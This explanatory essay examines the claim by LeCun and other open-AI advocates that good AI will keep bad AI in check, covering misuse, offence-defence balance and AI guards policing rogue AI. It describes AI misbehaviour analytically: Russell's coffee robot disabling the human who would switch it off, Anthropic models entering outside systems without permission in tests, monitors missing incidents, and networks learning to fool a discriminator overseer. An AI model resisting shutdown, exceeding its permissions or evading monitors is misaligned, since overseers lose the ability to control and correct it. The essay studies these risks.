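# Can good AIs keep bad AIs in check? The argument of Yann LeCun and advocates of open AI

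## What do LeCun, Andreessen and other advocates of open AI claim?

Advocates of open AI argue that developers should distribute powerful AI widely instead of leaving it to a few companies, because good AI will keep bad AI in check. They accept that criminals and hostile governments will use AI, and most accept that some AI systems will behave badly on their own. But they expect more numerous or more capable systems in responsible hands to contain the damage.

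Yann LeCun is the French computer scientist most closely associated with the argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. He made his best-known statements while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and professor at New York University. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI companies, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, have made related arguments.

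Much of the dispute is about how developers release their models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. These are the billions of values that result from training and then guide the model's behaviour (Wright, 2024, *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*). Advocates usually call such models "open source", and Meta's Llama series was the leading example when LeCun was speaking. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface, and the provider can monitor them, limit what they do or cut them off.

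The difference matters most for guardrails, which are the training, filters and rules meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The provider of a hosted model can tighten its guardrails for every user at once. A company that has published a model's weights can't change the copies other people hold, and those people can remove the guardrails with further training.

"Bad AI" can mean a rogue AI or the misuse of an AI, a distinction the MIT professor Max Tegmark drew in an interview with Griffiths (2023). A rogue AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in Tegmark's account because it relentlessly pursues a goal that does not match theirs. Misuse occurs when a working AI obeys a person who wants to do harm. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, might prevent rogue AI, but it would not stop someone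 from using an obedient AI to commit mass murder.

### LeCun's statements of 2023 and 2024

LeCun gave an early version of this argument in June 2023, in an interview recorded before a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists him and Melanie Mitchell against the motion, and Tegmark and Bengio for it. In the interview, Griffiths asked him whether powerful AI would empower people who want to do horrible things. LeCun called the concern legitimate and as old as technology. He said that people had always found countermeasures, and that if bad actors had powerful AI, the good people, "considerably more numerous and well-funded", would have even better AI.

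That is an argument from resources. It also depends on the premise that the side with the stronger AI wins even where attacking is easier than defending. LeCun did not argue for that premise on that occasion. Researchers call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance.

His evidence at the time came from content moderation. Social media companies already used AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech, so AI, he said, was "the solution, it's not the problem". In an interview for *Yann LeCun*, an entry in TIME's 2023 list of influential people in AI, he said that automatic detection of hate speech on Facebook had been about 25% five years earlier, and that by the previous year systems took down 95% automatically. His wording doesn't make clear whether this means 95% of all hate speech or 95% of the hate speech Facebook removed, which would be a much weaker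 result. Facebook can also see and delete any post on its platform, an advantage few defenders have.

The same interviewer quoted a Stanford researcher who had compared Meta's release of its models to putting a grenade within reach of every shopper in a grocery store. LeCun replied that open generative models had been around for several years without being used on a massive scale for disinformation, cyberattacks or designing pathogens. He compared them to the printing press, which also spread falsehoods but was worth having. His account of the record was fair as of 2023, but the models available by then were weak, so their record is little evidence of how stronger ones would be used.

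LeCun was more guarded before the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he argued that open release lets a wide community test models, find vulnerabilities and repair them, and that it would help the United States build better models faster than its adversaries could. But he added, "That doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced." He also welcomed government work on common standards and guardrails.

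LeCun's famous phrase about good and bad AI comes from an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, in which he used it twice, about different dangers. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, first asked what would happen if AI strengthened attack more than defence. LeCun cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which he said had found that current systems gave no real help to people seeking recipes for bioweapons, but he conceded that "future systems are a different story". He said society could try to keep those systems secret and hope that the bad guys never got them, or it could open the technology as widely as possible and progress so fast "that the bad guys always trail behind". He preferred the second course, in which "it's my good AI against your bad AI".

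Perrigo later asked about someone who wants to dominate and programs that goal into a machine. LeCun replied that AI that behaved badly, "either by bad design or deliberately", would face "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police or armies. By including bad design, he extended the argument from misuse to rogue AI. Perrigo objected that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold in a world of open models. LeCun answered that the police keep their legal monopoly even though Americans can buy guns anywhere. He did not say what would take the place of law, courts and sheer numbers in a contest between machines.

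The line people often attribute to LeCun, "my good AI will defeat your bad AI", is a paraphrase. In both 2024 interviews he said "against", not "defeat", although in his remark about taking bad systems down he does predict that the good AI will win.

LeCun gave the fullest version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expected many groups to build gradually smarter systems, rather than somebody suddenly switching on a superintelligent machine, and he expected some groups to make theirs controllable and safe. If another system went rogue, he said, people could "use the good ones to go against the rogue ones", and so "it's going to be my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He had argued since 2016 that a machine built specially to stop a dangerous one would win.

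LeCun explained how good AIs could counter misuse with a hypothetical AI that the Russian government builds to persuade every American to vote a certain way. He said that by then, people will deal with the digital world through personal AI assistants at least as smart as the Russian system. These assistants will filter out its propaganda like spam, so their owners will never see it.

Fridman raised nuclear weapons as a counterexample, since it mattered a great deal who built them first. LeCun thought AI was different because breakthroughs spread quickly. Other groups had reproduced AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, within three months. He accepted that bad people would exist, but said "they're not going to have superior technology to the good people".

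This is somewhat at odds with what he had told TIME. Fast diffusion makes it unlikely that a villain will leap ahead of everyone, but it also shortens any lead the good side has, and in January that lead was his reason for going faster. If both sides end up with similar AI, the argument rests on the good side's advantage in numbers and money, which LeCun mentioned in 2023.

The good AIs in LeCun's account would be designed differently from those now in use. He agreed with critics that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Llama, "are not controllable". His safe systems would choose each action by optimising an objective with guardrails built in, such as obedience to humans. He had told Griffiths that this was a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works".

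### Andreessen and Zuckerberg

Andreessen reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. On 6 June 2023, about two weeks before the Toronto debate, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). It discusses five fears about AI and rejects four. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that software has no goals and is not alive. He shares the fear that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things".

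Andreessen thinks a ban on AI could not work, because AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses, and only a world government policing every computer could suppress it. He instead proposes enforcing existing laws, since hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and using defensive AI, meaning AI that detects, stops or repairs the harm done by other AI systems or their users. In the text on the site of his firm, a16z, he argues that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in bad hands also make it powerful for the people whose job is to prevent harm. He names cyberdefence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists as uses. His only worked example relies on a change to society's infrastructure rather than on defensive AI. To counter fake videos, he proposes cryptographic signatures with which people can prove that they and their recordings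 are real.

Andreessen's essay ends with a plan that includes the sentence "There should be no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever." His reasons are competition with the big companies and access for students and everyone else who might benefit. In a separate item, he assigns defence to "governments working in partnership with the private sector". In marginal notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asked how this fits with Andreessen's hostility to government interference, and suspected that Andreessen would welcome the state as long as it paid and did not regulate. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a government can buy defences without restricting models, but they mean that Andreessen relies on a strong central defender.

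Andreessen tied openness to security more directly in March 2024, in a conversation published as *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (Cowen, 2024). "It is really hard to do security without open source", he said. He recalled that programmers had once hidden their code to keep attackers from finding its flaws, then learned that this was a mistake. The lesson is well established for ordinary software, where outsiders read the code, report a flaw and see it fixed. It applies only partly to AI models, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, and a fix does not reach copies whose owners do not want it.

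Zuckerberg made his version of the argument in July 2024, in a letter that accompanied a new Llama release. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors with less. This makes explicit where the advantage would come from, which LeCun left vague. When both sides can download the same model, the side with more computing power can still run more copies of it, for longer. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. In August 2026 he published an essay in favour of broad distribution.

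### Three claims under one slogan

The slogan covers several claims, some much stronger than others. The most modest is that defenders can use AI too. LeCun, Andreessen and Zuckerberg all hold this view, and few critics deny it. Defenders used AI during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. But this claim alone is not a reason to publish weights, because defenders can use a hosted model without having its weights.

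To justify open release, advocates have to show that it helps defenders more than attackers. LeCun asserted this in January 2024, arguing that openness speeds progress and keeps the good side ahead. Zuckerberg makes the claim in his letter on the basis that defenders have more computing power. Andreessen came close to claiming a defensive advantage in his remarks on open source and security, but in his essay he defends open models mainly for other reasons.

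The boldest claim is that many AI systems will restrain one another without central control, in a multipolar world where many actors hold powerful AI and none dominates. LeCun's personal assistants, each screening messages for its owner, fit this claim better than his AI police, because police answer to an authority. Andreessen and Zuckerberg do not need the claim, since Andreessen calls on governments and Zuckerberg wants large institutions to check small offenders. Andreessen also denies that an AI could turn on people, which is the danger AI police would address. Of the three, only LeCun has offered good AI as a remedy for rogue AI as well as for misuse.

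### The fear of concentrated control

LeCun wants open models mainly for political reasons. On 29 October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors, and he told fellow researchers who had warned of AI's dangers that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition. In the post that DailyAI quoted, he wrote that if regulation killed open AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet". Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he called this outcome a "catastrophe". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described the concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so he thinks they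 need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers.

Wright, who is otherwise hard on LeCun, found this "a pretty strong argument". But he objected to LeCun's post claiming that people worry about AI risk only because they believe in a "hard take-off", a sudden jump to uncontrollable superintelligence. Wright pointed out that many opponents of open release fear more mundane disasters, such as someone using AI to engineer a bioweapon, crash the financial system, or blind enough satellites to panic a superpower.

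The worry about concentration does not depend on the slogan. Someone who thinks corporate control of AI is the worst outcome could favour open models even while expecting good AI to sometimes lose to bad AI. The worry also gives no reason to expect that good AI will win.

Meta had business reasons to agree with its chief scientist. Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, credited the open strategy with raising the company's share price, attracting scarce talent and putting pressure on rivals that charge for their models. LeCun told Fridman that Meta lost little by being open, because outside developers improved its models for free, and if they built something useful, Meta could buy it. When TIME asked about his employer, he said: "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent." He has continued to advocate openness since leaving the company, including in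 a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has not grown more worried as AI has improved. On 1 October 2026 *Fortune* published an interview with him and wrote in the headline that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. His reasons have changed little since 2023. He believes that the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals rather than from intelligence, that engineers will build machines to be subservient, and that the current technology is a dead end.

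In a talk on 1 April 2026, he told the audience that "AI sucks", according to Brown University (2026). He said that language models fool people into thinking they are smart, but are helpless in the physical world. He was especially critical of AI agents, which carry out actions rather than just answer questions, because almost none of them can predict the results of what they do.

This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that cannot foresee the results of its actions could still do a great deal of damage, even if it is unlikely to take over the world. Defensive agents also run on the same kind of model, so if LeCun is right about the technology, the AI police available today have the same defect as the systems they would have to stop.

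## If everyone has powerful AI, do defenders beat people who misuse it?

When people misuse AI, the systems on both sides do what their users want, so the outcome depends on the users' resources and on how hard the target is to protect. Advocates of open AI expect defenders to win because they will outnumber attackers, have more computing power, do research faster and use personal AI assistants to screen out hostile messages.

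### Numbers and computing power

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, and considers how AI might change each. One argument for defenders is that nearly everyone has a computer to protect and few people attack one, so when somebody discovers a new attack technique, antivirus companies can automatically warn everyone else. Attackers also trade tools, but defenders can read the forums where they do it. Lohn expects defensive AI agents to benefit from sharing in the same way.

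Defenders can also run a large AI model next to the systems it protects. An intruder must either use a small model on the victim's machine or send data out to a larger one and risk detection. This supports Zuckerberg's argument about computing power. But defenders have this advantage only inside their own networks. Someone searching public source code for flaws can do it at home without the victim noticing.

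Attackers often need to succeed only once, and having more defenders than attackers does not cancel that advantage. Lohn imagines a defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a much inferior offensive AI that finds a thousand. If the defensive AI missed just one of those thousand, the attacker has a way in. LeCun's argument works much better in another case Lohn considers, where the better AI finds everything the weaker one finds and more, so the attacker would need an equally good system.

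A defence can stop almost every attack and still fail to prevent a disaster. Suppose it stops 99.9% of attempts, and attackers make 1,000 independent attempts. The chance of stopping them all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. Letting through about one message in a thousand is fine for a spam filter, but one failure would be a disaster if the attempts were efforts to start a pandemic. To cut the risk of any failure to 1%, the defence would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts.

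With ten attempts instead of 1,000, the original defence would already hold the risk to about 1%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people are able to try, and wide distribution of AI could increase that number.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. A failed attack may reveal the attacker's methods. Defenders can also set up several barriers, as Lohn notes, and the attacker has to get through all of them. Five independent barriers that each stop only 75% of attempts would together stop 99.9%. But if all five rely on the same AI model, a trick that beats one may beat the rest.

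### The assistant as a spam filter

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun's main example of a defence against misuse was a personal assistant that filters out a hostile government's propaganda. Filtering is well suited to stopping persuasion, because the message has to pass through the assistant and one false story that gets through usually does limited harm.

Many other attacks don't go through an assistant. A virus infects people and a power cut affects them whatever software they use. The assistant can also be the target. Lohn points out that attackers can fool AI models with deceptive inputs, and that more advanced models have so far been harder to secure. Someone who finds a way to fool a popular assistant could fool millions of copies of it. The variety of assistants that LeCun wants for political reasons would help, since a trick that works on one might fail on another.

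The filter also depends on the assistant being as smart as the propaganda system, and an old or cheap assistant might not be. When Fridman suggested that nobody would ever get far ahead, LeCun agreed and described history as "a cat and mouse game" in which every advance meets a countermeasure. But countermeasures often arrive after the first attacks, and the harm done in the meantime varies greatly.

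### Does openness keep defenders ahead?

An open release gives attackers the same weights as everyone else on the same day. This is a problem for LeCun's hope that bad actors will "always trail behind", because any lead that defenders keep has to come from something other than the weights.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how such leads arise. A developer spends an amount of money i on computing power for training and gets a model with performance p = f(i). The function f improves over time, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer calculations. This has two consequences:

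- **Access effect:** reaching a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

Together, these effects mean that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the biggest spenders' models, then spread. By the time smaller developers can afford an ability, the leaders have something better, which they could use for defence. The lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, as it has in recognising handwritten digits. Pilz and colleagues note that even then, the richer side can run more copies of its model, or run them faster.

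This model assumes at first that people can use only the AI they train themselves. But when a company publishes its weights, attackers can use its AI without paying to train it. Defenders still have more computing power, and they may have access to a better model that its developer has kept back. They therefore keep their lead in quality only if the best model is not released. LeCun can reply that openness speeds up research, but attackers would benefit from that research too.

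For now the best models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines several tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. It had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison included only publicly available closed models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. But a private model helps a hospital or a water company only if its developer uses it on their behalf.

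Other estimates are somewhat longer. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, puts it at about 4.4 months. Public tests may understate the lag. On the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

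Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in hacking ability is more relevant to misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave an estimate near the top of that range.

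Anthropic tried to use such a lead in 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected defenders so that they could fix flaws first. About five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, reported that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a comparable open-weight model. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people believe that restricting access gives defenders time. Still, this is a fairly clear case of defenders getting a head start because a developer kept its weights private.

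### Why the answer differs between software and pathogens

Whether a few months are enough depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978 to help explain when states go to war. States gain less from attacking when defence is easy. By a traditional rule of thumb, an invading army needs three soldiers for every defender. Many specialists think attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though Lohn finds no consensus.

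*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. One of its examples is AI that predicts protein structures, which can help people discover medicines or design harmful biological agents. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable system of this kind might not easily find a cure for a harmful agent that a weaker one had helped to create.

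Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more, which is roughly what happens when everyone gets better AI. Pilz and colleagues summarise the answer as highly variable, with missiles likely to favour the attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and attacks on software flaws, extra investment by both sides helped attackers at first, but helped defenders once investment was high enough.

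A simplified calculation shows how this could work in software. Suppose attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which on average are a share p(1 − p) of all flaws. This share is 9% when p is 10%, peaks at 25% when p is 50%, and is below 5% when p is 95%.

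This is probably the strongest case for LeCun's position. Defenders would not need better AI than attackers if both had very good AI and software had a limited number of flaws. Lohn likewise thinks defenders might eventually fix most flaws and leave even superhuman attackers with little to exploit. Before then, though, there could be a dangerous period when AI can find many flaws but not nearly all of them.

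The calculation leaves out the time needed to fix flaws. Suppose both sides find a flaw on the same day, perhaps because they use the same open model. The attack takes one day to prepare, but installing the fix on every machine takes 30 days. Some machines are then exposed for 29 days, even though both sides have equal AI. If AI cuts the attacker's preparation to an hour, that rises to almost 30 days. Defenders need to install fixes faster or find the flaw well before the attacker does. A head start of 93 days would be enough in this example.

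Something similar can happen in practice. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used an open-weight model to identify flaws in the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

Some systems stay exposed for much longer than a month. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI often favours offence, partly because power grids and water systems can run unpatched software for years or even decades. Operators can't always shut a system down to update it, and sometimes the software's maker has gone out of business. The paper accepts that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is more resilient, and its claim about cyberattacks is mainly about critical infrastructure.

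Lohn agrees that installing patches usually takes much longer than writing them, but he is more hopeful about organisations that lack security staff. AI could configure their defences, review old code and check whether an update will break anything. Operators have good reason to be careful with updates, since a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. Lohn concludes that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, and he calls his assessments preliminary.

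He makes a good case against treating all of cyberspace as offence-dominant. But Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends only on a few important systems being slow, because attackers can choose to attack those.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than attacks on software, because nobody can update the human body against every possible virus in advance. Defenders have to identify a new pathogen before they can make a specific vaccine or cure, then test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spreads. Even the exceptionally fast first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first use in national vaccination programmes. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it can do less to shorten clinical trials and manufacturing. A lead of a few months over attackers in AI would not by itself make up for this delay.

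Hendrycks and colleagues propose that when a technology can be used for both good and harm, society should spread it widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because the same weights might help one user patch a server and another design a pathogen. A developer cannot release the weights for defensive uses only.

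### Would restriction disarm the defenders?

Restricting access also hurts defenders. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it can slow the spread of defensive uses. If only approved customers can use the strongest models, a small hospital might have to go without them while a rich criminal group finds another way to get one. Even Fasano and colleagues, who argue that Z.ai's model has significantly strengthened malicious hackers, say it can help defenders too.

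In a 2024 letter reported by TIME, Zuckerberg argued that keeping models closed would not stop America's rivals from getting them. He wrote that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies could not prevent it from stealing their models' weights. If all models were closed, he argued, a few big companies and hostile states would have the strongest AI, while start-ups and universities would not. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free".

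Zuckerberg's argument is plausible for a state with a large intelligence service. It is much weaker for a lone criminal or a small terrorist group, who probably could not steal a model from a major company but could easily download one. Restricting models would not keep these people away from powerful AI forever, because training gets cheaper every year, but it could delay them. The delay would be valuable in software if defenders used it to fix flaws, and in biology if governments used it to prepare for outbreaks.

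### When the large actor is the bad one

Zuckerberg relies on governments and large institutions to check smaller offenders. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected authoritarian states to use models like Llama to hold on to power and commit injustices. He also said AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are a greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources.

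The argument from computing power has a serious problem. If the side with more computers usually wins, a government that spies on its critics will usually beat them, even when both use the same open model. An advocate of openness could answer that such a government will have AI in any case, and that its critics are better off with a free model than with none. That is a fair defence of giving the critics access, but it does not show that they would win.

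### Speeding up defence

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a middle position called defensive acceleration, which means speeding up the technologies that favour defence. LeCun expects progress in general to keep the good side ahead, but Buterin wants people to choose what to advance first. His examples in biology include cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of outbreaks. Andreessen's proposal to sign genuine videos cryptographically is similar.

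Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this would be enough, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to build than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development worldwide. Their objection is strongest against defences that have to match each new weapon, as vaccines often do. Air filters, by contrast, can remove many kinds of airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified. But someone has to pay for them and install them in schools, offices and trains before an attack, which better AI models don't do on their own.

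## Would AI systems reliably police other AI systems?

The police can arrest a person who misuses AI, but not a rogue AI program. If the program has copied itself to other computers, the people responsible for it may not be able to switch it off either. LeCun proposes using another AI to stop it.

### Would a specialised guard win?

In a February 2016 Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious, LeCun argued that a specialized AI could defeat a malevolent general one (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). He noted that engineers could already build machines with superhuman skill at one task, such as a $30 toy that beats people at chess. If somebody built a malevolent machine with general intelligence, others could build a narrow one "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy" it. LeCun expected the narrow machine to win if both had equal computing resources,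 because it could devote all of them to the fight while its opponent was also trying to take over the world.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the label literally and did not discuss the plan. But he objected to the idea that critics feared malevolence. They were concerned about AI that does harm while pursuing some other goal. Such a system would be harder to police because much of the time it would appear to be working as intended.

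LeCun repeated the argument in 2019 without the label. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an article arguing that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long Facebook discussion that followed. In it, LeCun wrote that a machine designed solely to neutralise a dangerous one "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones".

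Focus alone gives the guard a modest advantage. If both machines have the same computing power and the rogue spends a fifth of its power on other plans, the guard has 1.25 times as much for the fight. The rogue can cancel this advantage by postponing its other plans until the guard is gone.

Specialisation helps less in policing AI than in chess, where the rules never change. A rogue AI could persuade an employee to help it, hire someone who does not know who is paying, or move to computers in another country. To keep up, the guard would need to understand people, money and law, so it would no longer be a specialist. Specialised machines also do not always win in practice. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, is a general-purpose model.

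LeCun's argument therefore has a problem whether the guard AI is narrow or general. People could trust a narrow guard more easily, but a general opponent might get around it. A general guard might keep up, but its makers would have to solve the same alignment problem that somebody failed to solve for the rogue AI.

Elsewhere in the 2019 discussion, he made the better point that even a superintelligent machine needs hardware, which makes it vulnerable to physical attack, and that a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. A guard does not have to be brilliant to cut the power to a data centre, but it does have to know which one and act before the rogue AI has spread.

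Early on, the defenders should have far more computing power, because companies and governments own most of the large data centres. They could lose this advantage if they were slow to notice. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no more capable than humans could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated.

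Misbehaviour by AI systems can be hard to detect even for a company monitoring its own models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered outside organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company had used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but the search at first missed the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Anthropic had its own records to search, but a rogue AI on someone else's computer might leave none that an AI policing it could read.

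### What if the guard goes wrong?

Early in the 2019 discussion, a commenter argued that an AI told to make money in the stock market would resist being shut down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported this with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The example shows that a machine can have a reason to harm people without any built-in drive to survive or dominate. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a probability q that a human switches it off first. The robot also has a button that disables the human. If pressing the button carries no risk, doing so raises the robot's chance of success from 1 − q to 1, so its best strategy is to press it, however small q is.

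Zador replied that harming people would carry some risk, because humans might retaliate or build "protector robots" solely to stop other robots from killing people. In the same calculation, let r be the probability that the protectors stop a robot that has pressed the button. The robot benefits from pressing only if r is smaller than q. When q is 2%, a 5% chance of being stopped is enough to deter it. But if the robot has already misbehaved and faces a 95% chance of being switched off, the protectors would have to be more than 95% reliable. Protectors would therefore be much better at deterring robots that people mostly leave alone than robots that people are already trying to shut down.

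Russell called this solution "frankly terrifying" and said he supposed the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took him to mean that protector robots could make matters worse, because they would carry weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun answered that these systems would be like police rather than soldiers, and that their jurisdiction would be "strictly AI systems, not humans".

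That limit would help, but it is itself a guardrail that a faulty guard might not follow. It would also be hard to apply. If a rogue AI is running in a data centre that serves hospitals, shutting the centre down harms patients. If the AI's owner insists that it is working properly, the guard has to override a human to stop it.

LeCun also suggested that if an AI became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objectives, people could build an equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes, such as images, and a second, the discriminator, tries to spot them. Bengio, who helped invent the method, pointed out a weakness. Discriminators tend to be biased, and if the discriminator stops learning while the first network keeps training against it, the first network may produce one kind of output that reliably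 gets past the discriminator. An AI overseer would also have to keep learning, and people would need some way to tell whether it was learning the right things.

AI guards might also do their work badly. A model that does well at ordinary tasks might do worse at monitoring other AIs, and its output might not reveal this, so its operator would have to test it on monitoring specifically.

### Police without a state

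In the TIME interview, Perrigo objected that nobody would hold a monopoly on force in a world of open AI, and LeCun pointed to American gun ownership. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. So by his own account, his example is a country where widely available weapons do great harm even though there are police.

He is right that police do not need to own every gun, but they rely on much more than firepower. A gunman has one body, can't copy himself, and usually fears prison. Officers can call for reinforcements, and most of the public will help them. AI police would need some equivalent of these advantages, and three practical matters would need settling first.

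Somebody would have to authorise AI systems to police other AI systems. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI under human control would have to obey the law, because its owners would be liable for what it did, so LeCun's good AI might not be allowed to stop the bad one. In many countries it is a crime to break into another person's computer, even to stop an attack. Such laws would not constrain a rogue AI, and a defensive AI that broke them could provoke a public backlash.

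Somebody would also have to pay for this policing. People will buy an assistant that protects their own accounts, but they have less reason to pay to hunt down a rogue AI that threatens everyone, because they would benefit even if others paid. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, as they do to fund the ordinary police.

Somebody would also have to be able to restrain, replace and switch off the AI guards. A government could do this, perhaps with the large companies that own the data centres. But whoever commanded the strongest guards would hold much of the concentrated power that LeCun wants open AI to prevent. If nobody commanded them, many separate AIs would have to police one another.

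### Brin's rival AIs

The science-fiction writer David Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, makes the fullest positive case for that second arrangement. He thinks most people imagine AI as a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob or a single all-powerful machine, and that all three lead to disaster. He wants the most powerful AIs to be separate individuals, so that each can be held responsible for its actions and compete with the others.

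Brin (2026) suggests that AIs would earn extra memory, processor space or access to real-world resources for exposing their rivals' faults. AIs that grew more capable while acting benevolently could reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, so that none became too big for fair competition. His models are markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, in which people with opposing interests catch one another's mistakes. He calls such rivalry the only method that has ever tamed human predators.

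One strength of the plan is that checking an accusation can be much easier than discovering a fault. A human auditor who would never have found a hidden payment could confirm it once a rival AI pointed to the account. People could then supervise AIs more capable than themselves, at least where they can check the evidence.

But an AI that earned computing power by accusing others would have a reason to invent accusations, and one that won often could become too strong to challenge. Brin expects cheating and agrees with a reader that competition needs rules and referees. He still leaves much of the design to the AIs themselves, writing that "there comes a point when you must trust your children".

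Brin's proposal requires much more than publishing a model's weights. Each copy would need an identity and rewards for honest reporting, and there would have to be a referee. The proposal also differs from LeCun's plan, because Brin wants AIs to have a sense of self and interests of their own, while LeCun wants them to be subservient.

### Would the guards be independent?

Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, says that mutual accountability requires a diversity of "types, designs and minds". A small calculation shows why. Suppose 20 AIs can each see that another AI is misbehaving, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If they are copies that always behave alike, the chance is 80%, the same as with a single AI.

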